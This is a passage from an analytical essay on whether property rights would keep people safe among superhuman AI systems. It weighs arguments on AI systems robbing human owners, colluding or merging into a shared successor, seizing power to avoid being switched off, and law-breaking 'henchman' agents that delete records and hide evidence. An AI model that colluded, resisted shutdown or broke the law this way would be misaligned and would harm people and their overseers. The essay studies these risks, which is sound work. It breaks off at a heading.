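*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes stronger rights, under which AI systems would own the computing power they need to exist and their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a system behaves. These rights would be inalienable, much like a person's right to their own body, and deleting such a system would be a crime. Sekatskaya thinks the main reason an AI far more intelligent than people would seize power is that people could switch it off, so protecting it from this would remove most of the motive.

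Sekatskaya gives several reasons such systems would keep the bargain afterwards. They might have come to share some human values and choose to keep them. There would probably be many of them, built differently and under different governments, and they would have a common interest in stopping any one system from taking over. They would also rely on people for electricity, chips and repairs, which a war would disrupt.

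Her proposal avoids one weakness of a simple ban on deletion, because an AI with its own computers could work towards its own goals. But Arbel and colleagues hoped that courts could deter AI systems by threatening to take their money, energy and computing power, and a court could never take a system's essential computing power if it were inalienable. Each copy of a system might also have its own right to computing power, since every copy needs a computer to run on, and Sekatskaya leaves open how to count copies. She also grants that robots might eventually do all the physical work, after which AI systems would no longer need people to keep the power on.

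Companies might have little reason to build AI systems that could keep their own earnings. When Filan raised this, Assadi replied that companies would have a strong incentive to build systems that wanted to pay them back. Filan pointed out that a company able to do that could probably make a system do whatever the company wanted, so property rights would add little. Assadi agreed that property rights would be pointless if companies could be certain of keeping that ability. He expects the first systems to be easy to train this way, but thinks later ones may drift from their makers' intentions, and people would then need another source of safety. As a compromise, the law could give the maker a share of the AI's earnings.

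### Safe without being useful

Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* doesn't depend on people doing anything useful. If he is right, Hanson's comparison of humans to retirees could hold for a very long time.

Assadi's argument starts from an economy in which many AI systems own property, work for wages and trade with one another. They work and invest because they expect to keep what they earn. If some of them robbed human owners, the others would have reason to worry that they might be next. Those that felt threatened would invest less or demand higher pay, leaving less for the robbers to buy. He thinks these losses would usually outweigh the gain from robbery, even if robbing people were easy.

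He illustrates this with Alaska, whose total wealth apart from federal property he puts at about $1 trillion. The other states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and would easily win any war that followed. Shared equally among other Americans, the money would come to about $2,900 each. Assadi accepts that law and fellow feeling partly explain why nobody proposes this, but he thinks the main reason is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards.

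Filan wasn't convinced by the comparison with Alaska, because Alaskans could inflict losses on an invader, they do useful work, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. None of this would be true of idle people among far more capable machines. Since several things protect Alaskans at once, Alaska is a poor test of Assadi's claim.

Assadi replied with a hypothetical economy of humans and three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing ability. If the B and C systems robbed the humans for being useless, the A systems would notice that they were now at the bottom. They might still have work, but newer models would eventually replace them, and they would then be idle owners living on savings. They would therefore have good reason to oppose a rule that idle owners lose everything. The B systems could reason the same way about their own future.

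### What happened in Russia

Assadi cites the evidence of War Communism, the Bolsheviks' economic policy from 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, banned most private trade and seized grain from peasants. According to Assadi, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and urban wages by about two-thirds. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their combined population.

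Economic historians give broadly similar figures. In *An Economic History of the USSR*, Alec Nove put large-scale industrial output in 1921 at about a fifth of its 1913 level, and farm output at about three-fifths. Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison (2011) found that Russia's economy held up better in the First World War than historians had thought, and that average income had fallen to less than half its 1913 level by 1919. The worst losses therefore came under the Bolsheviks, when the country also faced a civil war and a foreign blockade. Seizing property probably did a great deal of damage, but nobody can say exactly how much of the collapse it caused.

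The recovery is less helpful to Assadi. In March 1921 Lenin replaced grain seizures with a tax and let peasants sell what was left, and he soon allowed small private businesses. He didn't return land to the old landlords or large factories to their shareholders, and foreigners who had lent to the tsar got nothing. Even so, output had nearly returned to its pre-war level by 1928. Peasants needed to know that they could keep most of their harvest, but they didn't need landlords to grow wheat. The Leeds couple live on the work of other people or machines, so they have more in common with the landlords than with the peasants.

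Later events support Assadi again. The peasants who had gained land from the landlords' ruin in 1917 began to lose it in 1929, when Stalin started forcing them onto collective farms. Millions died in the famine that followed. An AI system that knew this history might hesitate to help seize anyone's property.

### Leaving out only the useless

Filan argued that AI systems could rob only the owners who produced nothing and protect everyone who still did some work. An AI system with a job would have nothing to fear at the time, and the economy would lose no workers.

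Assadi's answer depends on AI systems expecting to become useless themselves. Filan thought this plausible, but said progress might eventually reach physical limits, after which the best systems would stay the best. Assadi thought changes in fashion or in how companies work might favour different systems even then. Old systems might also stay useful if their owners could upgrade them indefinitely. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan replied that engineers could design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, unlike the human brain, which nobody designed.

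They also considered an economy in which the best systems never become obsolete and do, say, 60 per cent of the work, while weaker ones do the rest. The best systems have no reason to fear being robbed next, but they rely on workers who might. If the best systems robbed people, the weaker ones might strike or ask for higher wages. Filan wondered whether the strong would then rob the weak as well, since they could run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weak could threaten to wreck those computers first. He also thought that small, cheap systems would always be best for some repetitive jobs, so if the strong robbed the weak, they would end up having to build new ones.

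The A systems' position therefore matters most when they are numerous, hard to replace and able to act together. If the A systems did 2 per cent of the work instead of 40, the strongest systems could probably withstand a strike.

### Hens, mice and pigs

A different objection is that AI systems might not see taking people's property as theft. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of a farmer who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Someone who saw this wouldn't call him a thief or refuse to do business with him. Similarly, two AI systems could respect each other's property while dividing up everything that people owned.

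The supplement also describes a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let them make all the big decisions. The mice vote by running over a board with options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that people would soon hold nearly all the real power, though nobody could say exactly how the arrangement would end. They expect that AIs would likewise soon hold nearly all the real power in a world where slow and comparatively stupid humans legally own most of the Earth.

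They are probably right about the mice. When the New York hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million in trust for her dog, a judge cut the sum to $2 million. But courts also protect large fortunes that belong to babies, who don't understand the law either. Babies have relatives who look after their interests, and judges were once babies themselves. Assadi's argument requires AI systems to expect that they will someday be, at least partly, in the position of idle human owners.

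Unlike people, the hen also never had a legal claim to the eggs. The Leeds couple's names are in the same registers that AI systems would use for their own property. An AI that wanted the couple's house would have to alter a record that other AI systems rely on, or persuade them that the record no longer counted for humans. Either step would make the theft more conspicuous, though a new rule that only AI systems can own things would be simple to state.

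Assadi thinks differences in ability matter less than the animal examples suggest. He compares Amazon to an ice cream seller on a beach. The seller would probably never understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. Assadi thinks the seller gets property rights he can understand because he and Amazon belong to the same legal system. Assadi also draws on Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, to argue that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't explain an offer to them. If they could, they might pay ants to clean the insides of pipes.

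Filan replied that pigs seem to understand that they don't want to die, and people eat them anyway. If setting a good example mattered so much, people should already be sparing pigs in the hope that future AI systems would spare humans. Assadi answered that pigs can't respect others' rights in return, and that most people have never thought about how AI might treat them, whereas AI systems would know from the start that better ones were coming. This distinction is reasonable, but Filan noted that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, although they have thought more than anyone about how AI might treat humans.

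### When taking pays

Grace has also analysed when taking someone's property is profitable. By the simplest test, it is profitable if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of what its owner would produce. Suppose a plot of land is worth 100 to a machine and costs 30 to seize, while the person who farms it produces goods worth 50 to the machine. Taking the land is profitable because 70 is more than 50.

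Grace then noticed that this case has only one machine and one person, whereas law involves a large population. She describes law as a commitment by the majority to side with the victim whenever someone tries to dominate someone else. A group that wanted to rob people would have to recruit a new majority without anyone reporting the plot. If each member had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, a plot of 100 would have a 37 per cent chance of staying secret, and a plot of 500 less than 1 per cent. A successful robbery would also make another one easier to organise, so many of the robbers might expect to be victims later. Both obstacles would exist even if the machines lacked compassion.

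She thought both obstacles would be weaker if a sharp line separated the victims from everyone else. Each potential robber could then guess, without first having risky conversations, that others on his side would join in. The rest could treat the robbery as a special case that didn't threaten them. She therefore wanted people and machines to live under the same laws, and hoped for many kinds of machines and human-machine combinations that would blur the line.

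When a government mistreats one group, other people sometimes see a threat to themselves and sometimes don't. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, to leave the West Coast for camps. Many lost homes, farms and businesses. Most other Americans didn't conclude that their own property was in danger, and the wartime economy boomed. Assadi gives the contrasting example of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler. Niemöller turned against the regime when the persecution came closer to him than he had expected, reaching Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation.

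The disagreement can be put into a formula. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose an AI system gains G = 20, once, by taking people's property. With probability p, other AI systems then lose trust in property, which costs the taker L = 2 in every later period. Each period counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before, so a loss of 1 in every later period adds up to

0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 19

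The expected loss is therefore p × 2 × 19, or 38p. Leaving people alone is worthwhile if 38p is at least 20, which requires p to be about 0.53 or more.

| Illustrative situation | p | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most AI systems think they could be next | 0.8 | 30.4 | Leave people alone |
| Most see people as a special case | 0.2 | 7.6 | Take |
| A reliable pact between AI systems has a 70 per cent chance of working | 0.24 | 9.1 | Take |
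| One AI dominates everything | 0 | 0 | Take |

The third row starts from p = 0.8 and assumes that a working pact prevents any loss of trust, so p becomes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Assadi could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares on every number in the formula except p. Assadi thinks that robbing people would frighten many AI systems, so he would put p high. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares think other AI systems would learn almost nothing from it about how they would be treated, so they would put p close to zero. If AI systems robbed only useless owners, as Filan suggests they could, p would also be lower, by an amount that depends on how many systems expect to retire.

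The result also depends on how patient the AI systems are and how much people own. If each period counted for 99 per cent as much as the last, p would need to be only about 0.10, so people would be much safer among patient AI systems. At 90 per cent, the largest possible loss would be 18, less than the gain of 20, so an AI system would always do better by taking. If people owned 40 instead of 20, even certain distrust would not be enough to deter a theft. Dilution could help here, because people who own a small share of a vast economy are less worth robbing than people who own most of it.

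The calculation also assumes that the taker bears the whole loss. If other AI systems bore nine-tenths of it, the taker would lose at most 3.8 and would gain by taking even if distrust were certain to follow. The planters who wanted Cherokee land were in a similar position, because the government paid most of the cost of removing the Cherokee. AI systems as a group might then want human property left alone, but to protect it they would have to punish the systems that took it.

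### One AI, or many that act as one

Assadi accepts that his argument would fail against a single AI that controlled everything. In *The case for AI property rights*, he considers such an AI unlikely because it would probably require AI systems to improve themselves extremely fast.

He bases this on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Improvements come faster and faster if r is above 1, and gradually slow down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks r for AI has recently been about as likely to be above 1 as below it, but the estimates are very noisy. He also expects a sudden burst of progress to run short of chips and fresh data, since factories take time to build. Overall, he gives runaway improvement a 5 to 10 per cent chance.

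He thinks machines will more likely overtake people unevenly, one skill at a time, and spend years working in human companies under human law. His evidence from early 2026 was that AI models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. Such a gap suggests that AI systems won't overtake people at everything on the same day, but it is weak evidence of how long the two would work together, because gaps like that can close within months.

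Yudkowsky and Soares think it is very hard to predict whether one AI will dominate. They add that even if none does, several AIs could end up in the same position as a single dominant one by merging or by jointly building a successor that represents their combined goals. The AIs would want to do this to avoid competing with each other, and no other AI would be left to feel threatened when the successor took people's property.

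Separate AI systems might also cooperate more reliably than people do. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that they could inspect one another's minds to check whether a partner was planning to steal. If inspection were too difficult, they could redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, or supervise the construction of a new AI that all of them trusted. The deals this made possible might justify even a great deal of effort. People couldn't safely take part, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

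Assadi doubts that AI systems would ever trust one another this completely. Negotiators often fail to agree because each side hides its strength, or because neither can commit to keeping its promises. Greater intelligence doesn't automatically solve either problem. Today's AI systems run on neural networks, whose workings are opaque even to the systems themselves, and a party that helped to build an AI could hide a flaw in it. He expects machines to cooperate better than people, but thinks they would still have to judge one another partly by past behaviour. A system with a record of robbing its weakest neighbours would then look like a bad partner.

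Even imperfect cooperation between AI systems could endanger people. In the illustrative calculation, a pact with a 35 per cent chance of preventing distrust would bring p down from 0.8 to just below the threshold. The systems would also need to agree only that human owners don't count, which is much simpler than trusting each other about everything. Mind inspection could also help people, because systems that wanted to protect human owners could use it to find plotters early. Systems might want to protect owners because their makers had trained them to obey the law, or because they expected to need the same protection themselves.

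## Would secure property rights be enough to keep people safe?

Suppose Assadi is right that AI systems will leave human owners alone, and that governments also respect property rights and courts enforce every title. Many people would still be in danger, because most people own too little to live on. Even owners could lose much of what they care about through legal sales, taxes and competition.

### People who own too little

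The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest tenth of people own three-quarters of the world's wealth, while the poorest half own 2 per cent. Someone in the poorest half has about €6,500, according to Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). That would earn 89 cents a day at a return of 5 per cent, or about €3.60 a day at 20 per cent. Even if property rights fully protected it, either income would be too small to live on in a city like Leeds.

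The share of adults with less than $10,000 in wealth fell from almost 75 per cent in 2000 to just over 41 per cent in 2025, according to UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026*, which covers 56 markets that hold over 92 per cent of the world's wealth. The bank's chief economist attributes much of the fall to inflation, which can lift people past a fixed dollar line without making them richer. Total personal wealth grew by 10.8 per cent in dollars in 2025, partly because the dollar fell, but median wealth fell in most markets.

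What people own also matters. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that the poorest half have about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. They expect a cheap house to gain little from automation because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. They expect company shares to gain much more, but the richest tenth of American households own 93 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. According to InvestmentNews' *Global wealth grew at fastest pace in eight years during 2025*, the home is often the largest asset even for fairly rich households, those with up to $5 million. The Leeds couple, who have both a house and a fund full of shares, are unusually well prepared.

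People who can't live off their property depend on wages or on transfers from the state or their families. Transformative AI could take away the wages, and secure property rights wouldn't replace them.

### Hammers and hands

Trammell and Patel claim that the richest families will end up owning nearly everything. Their claim rests on the argument that this hasn't happened already because tools need workers. A workshop with ten carpenters gains a lot from its first ten hammers and very little from its thirtieth, so owners who keep buying hammers push down their own returns. They also make each carpenter more productive, which raises wages. Capital's share of income in rich countries has therefore stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent for a long time, even though the stock of capital has grown enormously.

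This correction would end if robots could swing the hammers. Each new machine would be useful no matter how many there already were, and the share of income going to owners would rise towards 100 per cent. Families that saved more or earned higher returns would then keep growing richer relative to the rest. If one family earned 20 per cent a year and another earned 18, and both reinvested everything, the ratio between their fortunes would double about every 41 years.

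Trammell and Patel think the rich will probably earn higher returns because many of the fastest-growing firms are private, and small investors can't buy into them. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, they think income inequality might settle at around 0.95 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all the income. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

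Poor countries would have a similar problem. They have been catching up with rich ones by importing machinery and making better use of their workers, which would stop working if nobody needed those workers. Oil and minerals would be of limited help, because natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, had reached a related conclusion about a year earlier by asking what money can buy. He argued that rich investors now struggle to turn money into results because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often uninterested in working for them. If AI could do the same work, investors could run more copies of it. Laine concluded that capital would matter more once such systems arrived, and that people who started without it would lose their main way of moving up. Scott Alexander's reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten,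 *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, quotes Laine's description of the best case, a "more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway".

Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but in *Dos Capital* he lists several premises that they leave unstated. The Earth has to remain fit for people to live on. People have to remain the main holders of capital and invest it sensibly, even though machines outthink them. Others have to respect people's property claims however large they are, even if they cover whole galaxies. The heavy tax on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend also needs a human government that can make owners pay. Perfect enforcement of property rights would protect even the largest claims, but it wouldn't keep capital in human hands or make people invest sensibly.

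### How a share can shrink while a fortune grows

Beren Millidge doubts that people could keep the whole of a growing economy even if they owned all of it at the start. For example, human owners might rent computer chips to two AI businesses. One business could earn £150 with the chips and the other £110, but the owners couldn't tell which was which. If they charged both £110, the first business would keep £40 as its own savings, which it could invest. To capture everything, the owners would have to know what the chips were worth to each business, and in a fast-changing economy the businesses would know this much better than the owners did.

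According to Millidge, feudal landlords could more easily set rents that took nearly everything their tenants didn't need, because a field's yield was fairly predictable and tenants had nowhere else to go. Factories changed this because landlords who understood wheat farming didn't know what a cotton mill could earn.

The AI can keep the £40 only if the law lets it own things. The property rights that Assadi, Salib and Goldstein recommend for the sake of peace would therefore also create the owners who might overtake people. Mowshowitz thinks lawmakers face an awkward choice, because AI systems would find it very difficult to trade without owning property, but if they could own it they would end up with all the capital, even if they never robbed anyone.

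A small calculation shows how dilution could work. Suppose people start with all the world's wealth, and each year 1 per cent of their share passes to AI owners. After *t* years they hold 0.99ᵗ of the total, which falls to a half when

t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 69

Suppose also that total wealth grows by 20 per cent a year. Human wealth then grows by almost 19 per cent a year (1.20 × 0.99 = 1.188).

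| Years | Human share of all wealth | Total wealth (start = 1) | Human wealth (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 74% | 237 | 176 |
| 69 | 50% | About 291,000 | About 145,000 |

People in this example become extremely rich even as their share of the world's wealth halves. Sustaining 20 per cent growth on Earth for 69 years would require extraordinary technology, so the last row is only an illustration, but the pattern doesn't depend on it.

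Millidge would consider a leak of 1 per cent far too small. He thinks that in booming economies, existing owners probably capture less than half of the new value. Suppose they capture exactly half, and newcomers, all of them AI systems, take the rest. Every existing fortune then grows by 10 per cent a year in an economy that grows by 20 per cent. The human share halves in about 8 years and falls to 1.3 per cent after 50, although human wealth is by then 117 times as large as at the start.

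Growth makes a shrinking share bearable. If the total grows by 20 per cent a year, people become poorer in absolute terms only if they lose more than a sixth of their share every year. If it grew by 3 per cent, losing slightly less than 3 per cent of their share each year would cancel the growth.

Rentiers have an extra disadvantage because they live on their wealth. If the share of their wealth that people spent each year were 5 percentage points higher than AI owners', the 1 per cent leak would become a yearly fall of about 6 per cent in people's share of total wealth, which would halve in 11 years instead of 69. Trammell and Patel make the same point about human families. They expect the future to belong to people who start rich, save nearly everything and prevent their heirs from spending it. AI systems with few needs could be very good at this.

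### Bread, land and electricity

Whether dilution hurts someone depends on what they want to buy. If machines can bake as much bread as anyone wants, the price of bread needn't rise when AI owners get richer. A family whose wealth has grown 176-fold can buy far more bread than they can eat, and somebody else's ability to buy more makes no difference to them.

Land is different because nobody can make much more of it. Suppose every owner, human or AI, wants to spend a constant fraction of their wealth on land. The price of land then rises as fast as total wealth, at 20 per cent a year, while human wealth grows at 18.8 per cent. People can therefore afford 1 per cent less land each year, and after 69 years they can afford half as much. How much someone can buy of anything in fixed supply depends more on their share of total wealth than on how much wealth they have.

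The couple in Leeds would be fairly safe from this because they already own their plot, but their grandchildren might never be able to afford one. Electricity is worse in one respect, since nobody can buy a lifetime's supply in advance. Suppose a household with an annual income of £20,000 spends £1,000 of it on electricity, and the price rises by 20 per cent a year for ten years because AI companies want more electricity than suppliers can provide. The bill reaches about £6,200. If the household's income comes from shares and has grown 5.6-fold, to £112,000, it can easily pay. If it has a fixed pension of £20,000, electricity takes 31 per cent of its income, and food will cost more too because farms and bakeries also use energy.

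The AI in Salib and Goldstein's example could therefore acquire the world's power supply by outbidding people for it rather than seizing it, and every contract would be valid. Millidge thinks people's long-term survival may depend on how far their needs overlap with what AI systems seek, and on whether expanding elsewhere is easier for AI systems than pricing people out.

This danger may be a long way off. Trammell and Patel see few signs that natural resources are about to take a larger share of the world's income, and note that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect the share to approach 100 per cent only when robot factories and solar panels begin to fill the world. Alexander expects land on Earth to become much more valuable if humanity spreads through space, because future populations can't make more of it. A modest suburban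 house could still lose value in the meantime, since much of its price reflects the building and the short journey to work.

### Losses that owners agree to

A tax can force people out of property that they own outright. Suppose the couple's house is worth £300,000 and they pay a yearly tax of 1 per cent of its market value, or £3,000. A company is then willing to pay £5 million for the plot, where it would put equipment for its computers, and the tax rises to £50,000. The company could earn enough from the land to pay that, but the couple can't, so they have to sell. They get the full price but lose a home they wanted to stay in.

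English homeowners don't face this problem at present, because council tax still depends on what a home would have sold for in 1991. Many American counties tax homes on their current value. In California, rising house prices left some owners with tax bills they could hardly pay, but residents were able to cap tax increases in 1978 because they could vote.

Economists often like taxes on land because owners can't move it abroad or make less of it. If robot factories could go anywhere, as Trammell and Patel expect, governments might depend more on taxing things that can't move, including people's homes. UBS's chief economist already expects governments to look to private wealth to make their debts cheaper to finance. He adds that they are less likely to target wealth when many people have a share of it.

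Owners can also sign their wealth away. Suppose a friendly AI agent offers the couple £40,000 a year for life in exchange for shares worth £500,000. A risk-free 8 per cent a year might seem generous to people who remember the returns of the 2020s. But if the shares would have grown at 18.8 per cent a year, by the tenth year the couple would have given up shares worth £2.8 million and received £400,000. An English court can set aside a contract that somebody obtained by fraud or undue pressure. It won't normally release an adult from a bad bargain on clear terms, and an agent that knew the couple well enough might persuade them without lying.

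The couple could have their own AI read the offer. Trammell and Patel expect that investors will eventually all get the best AI advice they can afford, which would make many such traps easy to avoid. But the couple would still need to know that the AI was working for them. Financial advisers who earn a commission on what they sell have already caused plenty of trouble, and an AI with a similar conflict of interest could be much more persuasive.

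Shareholders may lose control of what they own even if they never sell it and nobody breaks the law. Millidge worries that they can't control managers who are better informed than they are. In a typical British company, shareholders can't vote themselves a larger dividend than the directors recommend, so managers who preferred growth could reinvest the profits for decades. The couple would get richer on paper but receive nothing to live on. They could sell some shares, but the most likely buyers might be AI owners. Millidge thinks that once the managers were AI systems, people might pass the point of no return while they still owned most of the economy.

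### A state that no longer needs its citizens

A legislature could prevent most of these losses. It could cap taxes on homes, cancel unfair contracts, make companies pay dividends, and tax AI owners to support everyone else. People's safety would then depend on whether the legislature still acted in their interests.

Money already has a lot of influence on politics. In France and South Korea, the richest tenth of citizens provide most political donations, according to the World Inequality Lab. If companies run by AI held half of the world's wealth, they could pay for far more lobbying than people could. Instead of asking legislators to seize people's houses, they might ask for lower compensation when a developer takes land, or for a rule that lets managers keep profits indefinitely. Legislators could make either change by an ordinary vote.

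*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that governments have served people largely because they needed them. One of the paper's co-authors summarised its case about states in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. States rely on human minds to do their thinking and on human soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and citizens can vote, or revolt if the state treats them badly. The co-author claims that all of this dependence would weaken at roughly the same time as the economy stopped needing workers. Laine similarly argues that over the past two centuries, countries that wanted to be rich and strong had to educate their people and give them some freedom. A state that relied on machines would gain more by spending on machines than on education.

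Trammell and Patel are less worried. They argue that people can have power because they are needed for production or because they can cause destruction, and that AI might spread the second kind of power even as it removed the first. For example, someone who could make a dangerous virus would be hard to ignore. The commenter's reply seems stronger. A virus would mainly threaten other people, and the more a state ran on computers, the less it would have to fear from one. A government that did fear such attacks would have reason to control a large, free human population, or to want it smaller.

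Voting is a harder case for the pessimists, because people keep their legal right to vote when they lose their jobs. Trammell and Ho point out that almost every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour is worth little, especially the old. Taxpayers keep paying partly because the legal system, funded by the other taxpayers, punishes anyone who cheats. In principle this arrangement could last indefinitely. But today's taxpayers also have old parents and expect to grow old themselves, and the old vote in large numbers. If the taxpayers were instead a few rich owners, or machines, they might have no such reasons to keep paying.

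In his June 2026 essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Fernando Borretti thinks the rich would be no safer than anyone else. He pictures a pyramid with AI-run industry at the bottom, the state at the top and a thin layer of shareholders between them. The shareholders would be unnecessary because machines would do all the work, including the management, and the state could give the machines orders directly. In a serious war, he expects the state to requisition the shareholders' factories and arrest anyone who gets in the way. The same AI systems would immediately carry on with the same jobs under a new board of generals and politicians.

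Governments today usually hesitate to seize companies because frightened people stop working and investing. Borretti thinks this restraint would disappear, since obedient AI systems that own nothing would have no reason to care who owns a company and would keep working after a seizure. Assadi expects the opposite, because the AI systems Assadi imagines own property and worry about losing it. If Borretti is right about AI systems that own nothing, shareholders would be safer if AI systems had property too, even though the shareholders' stakes would then face dilution.

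He doesn't expect the politicians to last either. People are slow and need sleep, so states that left more decisions to machines would have the advantage in any conflict, and eventually human leaders would only choose from lists that the machines had prepared. *Against the permanent underclass*, a LessWrong essay, raises a related difficulty for anyone who hopes to be at the top of a very unequal society. It accepts that returns on capital will probably soar and that an unhappy underclass may form for a time, but asks how the capitalists could make themselves a permanent ruling class.

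Borretti's argument assumes that the state will do whatever is useful to it. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, aimed to offer a more positive vision of how people could live alongside AGI. He has also objected that law and democracy do more than ratify what the owners of capital want. British history partly supports him. Parliament imposed heavy inheritance taxes that the peers who owned much of the country's land did not want.

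*Liberalism Forever* supports him with the example of Karl Marx. Marx saw that wages were under pressure and that capital and power were collecting in a few hands, and he predicted a crisis that only the end of capitalism could resolve. Today wages are far higher than in his time, inequality is lower and more people share political power. *Liberalism Forever* credits this to the liberal institutions of the early industrial countries, which helped produce economic growth and then steered it away from the worst outcomes.

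But Laine and Kulveit can explain the same history. Workers in Marx's time could strike, factories couldn't run without them, and governments soon needed millions of them as soldiers. It's unclear whether their bargaining power made liberal institutions work or came from those institutions. Transformative AI would remove the bargaining power but leave the institutions in place, at least at first, and nobody has seen what happens then.

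### A thin slice of a very large economy

The most hopeful reply is that people wouldn't need much. Alexander describes the idea that a tiny amount of redistribution and some private charity might let even the poor live like kings, though he notes that others strongly object. He also thinks it fairly likely that governments would redistribute more than that, because voters who tolerate billionaires today for the growth they bring might feel less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because a government would no longer need to let people keep their earnings to get them to work hard.

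The World Inequality Lab estimates that even a modest minimum tax on people with fortunes above about 100 million could raise between 0.45 and 1.11 per cent of the world's annual output. Output is now roughly $14,000 per person, so the tax would give everyone between $63 and $156 a year. If output grew by 20 per cent a year while the population and the tax's share of output stayed the same, that payment would double about every four years.

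| Years of 20 per cent growth | Yearly payment per person at 0.45% of output | At 1.11% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $63 | $156 |
| 10 | $390 | $960 |
| 30 | $15,000 | $37,000 |

After 30 years, a tax too small for most of the rich to notice could keep everyone on Earth in reasonable comfort, provided that food, housing and energy hadn't become much more expensive. After ten years, each person's share of the same tax would barely cover a month's rent in Leeds. If wages disappeared early in the boom, governments would need a far higher tax just when owners were richest relative to everyone else.

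Governments might also find taxes harder to collect. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) warn in *Token Taxes* that AGI threatens to erode the tax base. Governments now get much of their revenue from wages, and capital is easier to move than labour. Suppose two countries have £100 billion of machinery each, and one raises its tax so that owners put all their new investment in the other. If machinery earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much as its neighbour in about eight years. At 100 per cent, it will take about seven months. Trammell and Patel conclude that a high tax on capital would need cooperation between nearly all countries, and fear that a country that refused might soon be too rich and powerful for the others to punish.

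Most of the people who own almost nothing live far from the companies that would pay the tax. The average income is about €10 a day in Sub-Saharan Africa and €125 in North America and Oceania. The World Inequality Lab estimates that poor countries send about 1 per cent of world output to rich ones each year through the financial system, roughly three times what they receive in development aid. The Leeds couple could at least vote for a government that controlled some of the machines, but a family in Malawi would depend on the votes of foreigners. Rich countries' combined development aid has stayed well below 1 per cent of their income for decades.

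## Can AI systems and laws be designed to make the protection hold?

Property rights can't protect people if machines ignore the law, and may not protect them if machines lawfully buy up everything. To address both dangers, lawyers and economists have proposed changing how companies build AI systems, what machines may own, what people own, or how easily a legislature can repeal a guarantee. Most of these changes could work while human judges and police are still the strongest force in a country. It is harder to say what each would preserve (the institution of property, its rules or people's existing holdings) and who would enforce it once machines were stronger than people.

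### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Suppose the manager of a pension fund orders an AI agent to delete the Leeds couple from the fund's books and hide the evidence. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should build agents that would refuse. Such an agent works loyally for its user, but only within the law. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever it expects its user to benefit. A henchman would avoid most crimes because its user might get caught, but it would delete the couple's records if it were sure that nobody would find out.

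O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate a few laws into code, as earlier writers imagined, because AI systems can now read statutes and judgments for themselves. A developer could train an agent to obey the law in general, and the agent could look up the current rules and consult a lawyer in hard cases. It wouldn't have to obey every rule, since murder and breaches of the constitution matter much more than jaywalking.

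"Law-Following AI" is most concerned about governments using AI henchmen, meaning agents that will break the law for whoever they serve. A human official may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but a henchman has no such reason to refuse. The paper therefore proposes that governments test agents before giving them sensitive work, since it is often hard to sue the state afterwards. It also suggests that courts let people cancel bad contracts that a henchman talked them into, and that computer chips be designed to run only agents certified to obey the law.

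All this would impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, under which someone who acts for another must still obey the law. But O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report doubts that duties could work entirely without rights. A fair hearing on whether an AI agent broke the law might require a lawyer for the agent, a right of appeal and some defences.

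Tests, certificates and lawsuits work only if someone is strong enough to enforce them. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, doubts that punishment would restrain AI agents more capable than people, because it might be impossible to switch them off and nobody knows whether the threat of being switched off would deter them. He prefers an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished people who obey rules to avoid punishment from people who use the rules to judge their own conduct. An AI agent that used the law in the second way would obey it even when nobody could force it to.

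The main attraction of law-following AI is that the couple wouldn't need to be stronger than the machines, because each machine would follow the law without being forced to. If this worked, it would protect the institution of property very well, and it would protect the couple's holdings from anyone who tried to take them illegally. Whether companies can build such agents is an open question. Kolt points out that it is already difficult to make AI agents follow their users' instructions reliably.

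### Which law, and whose reading of it

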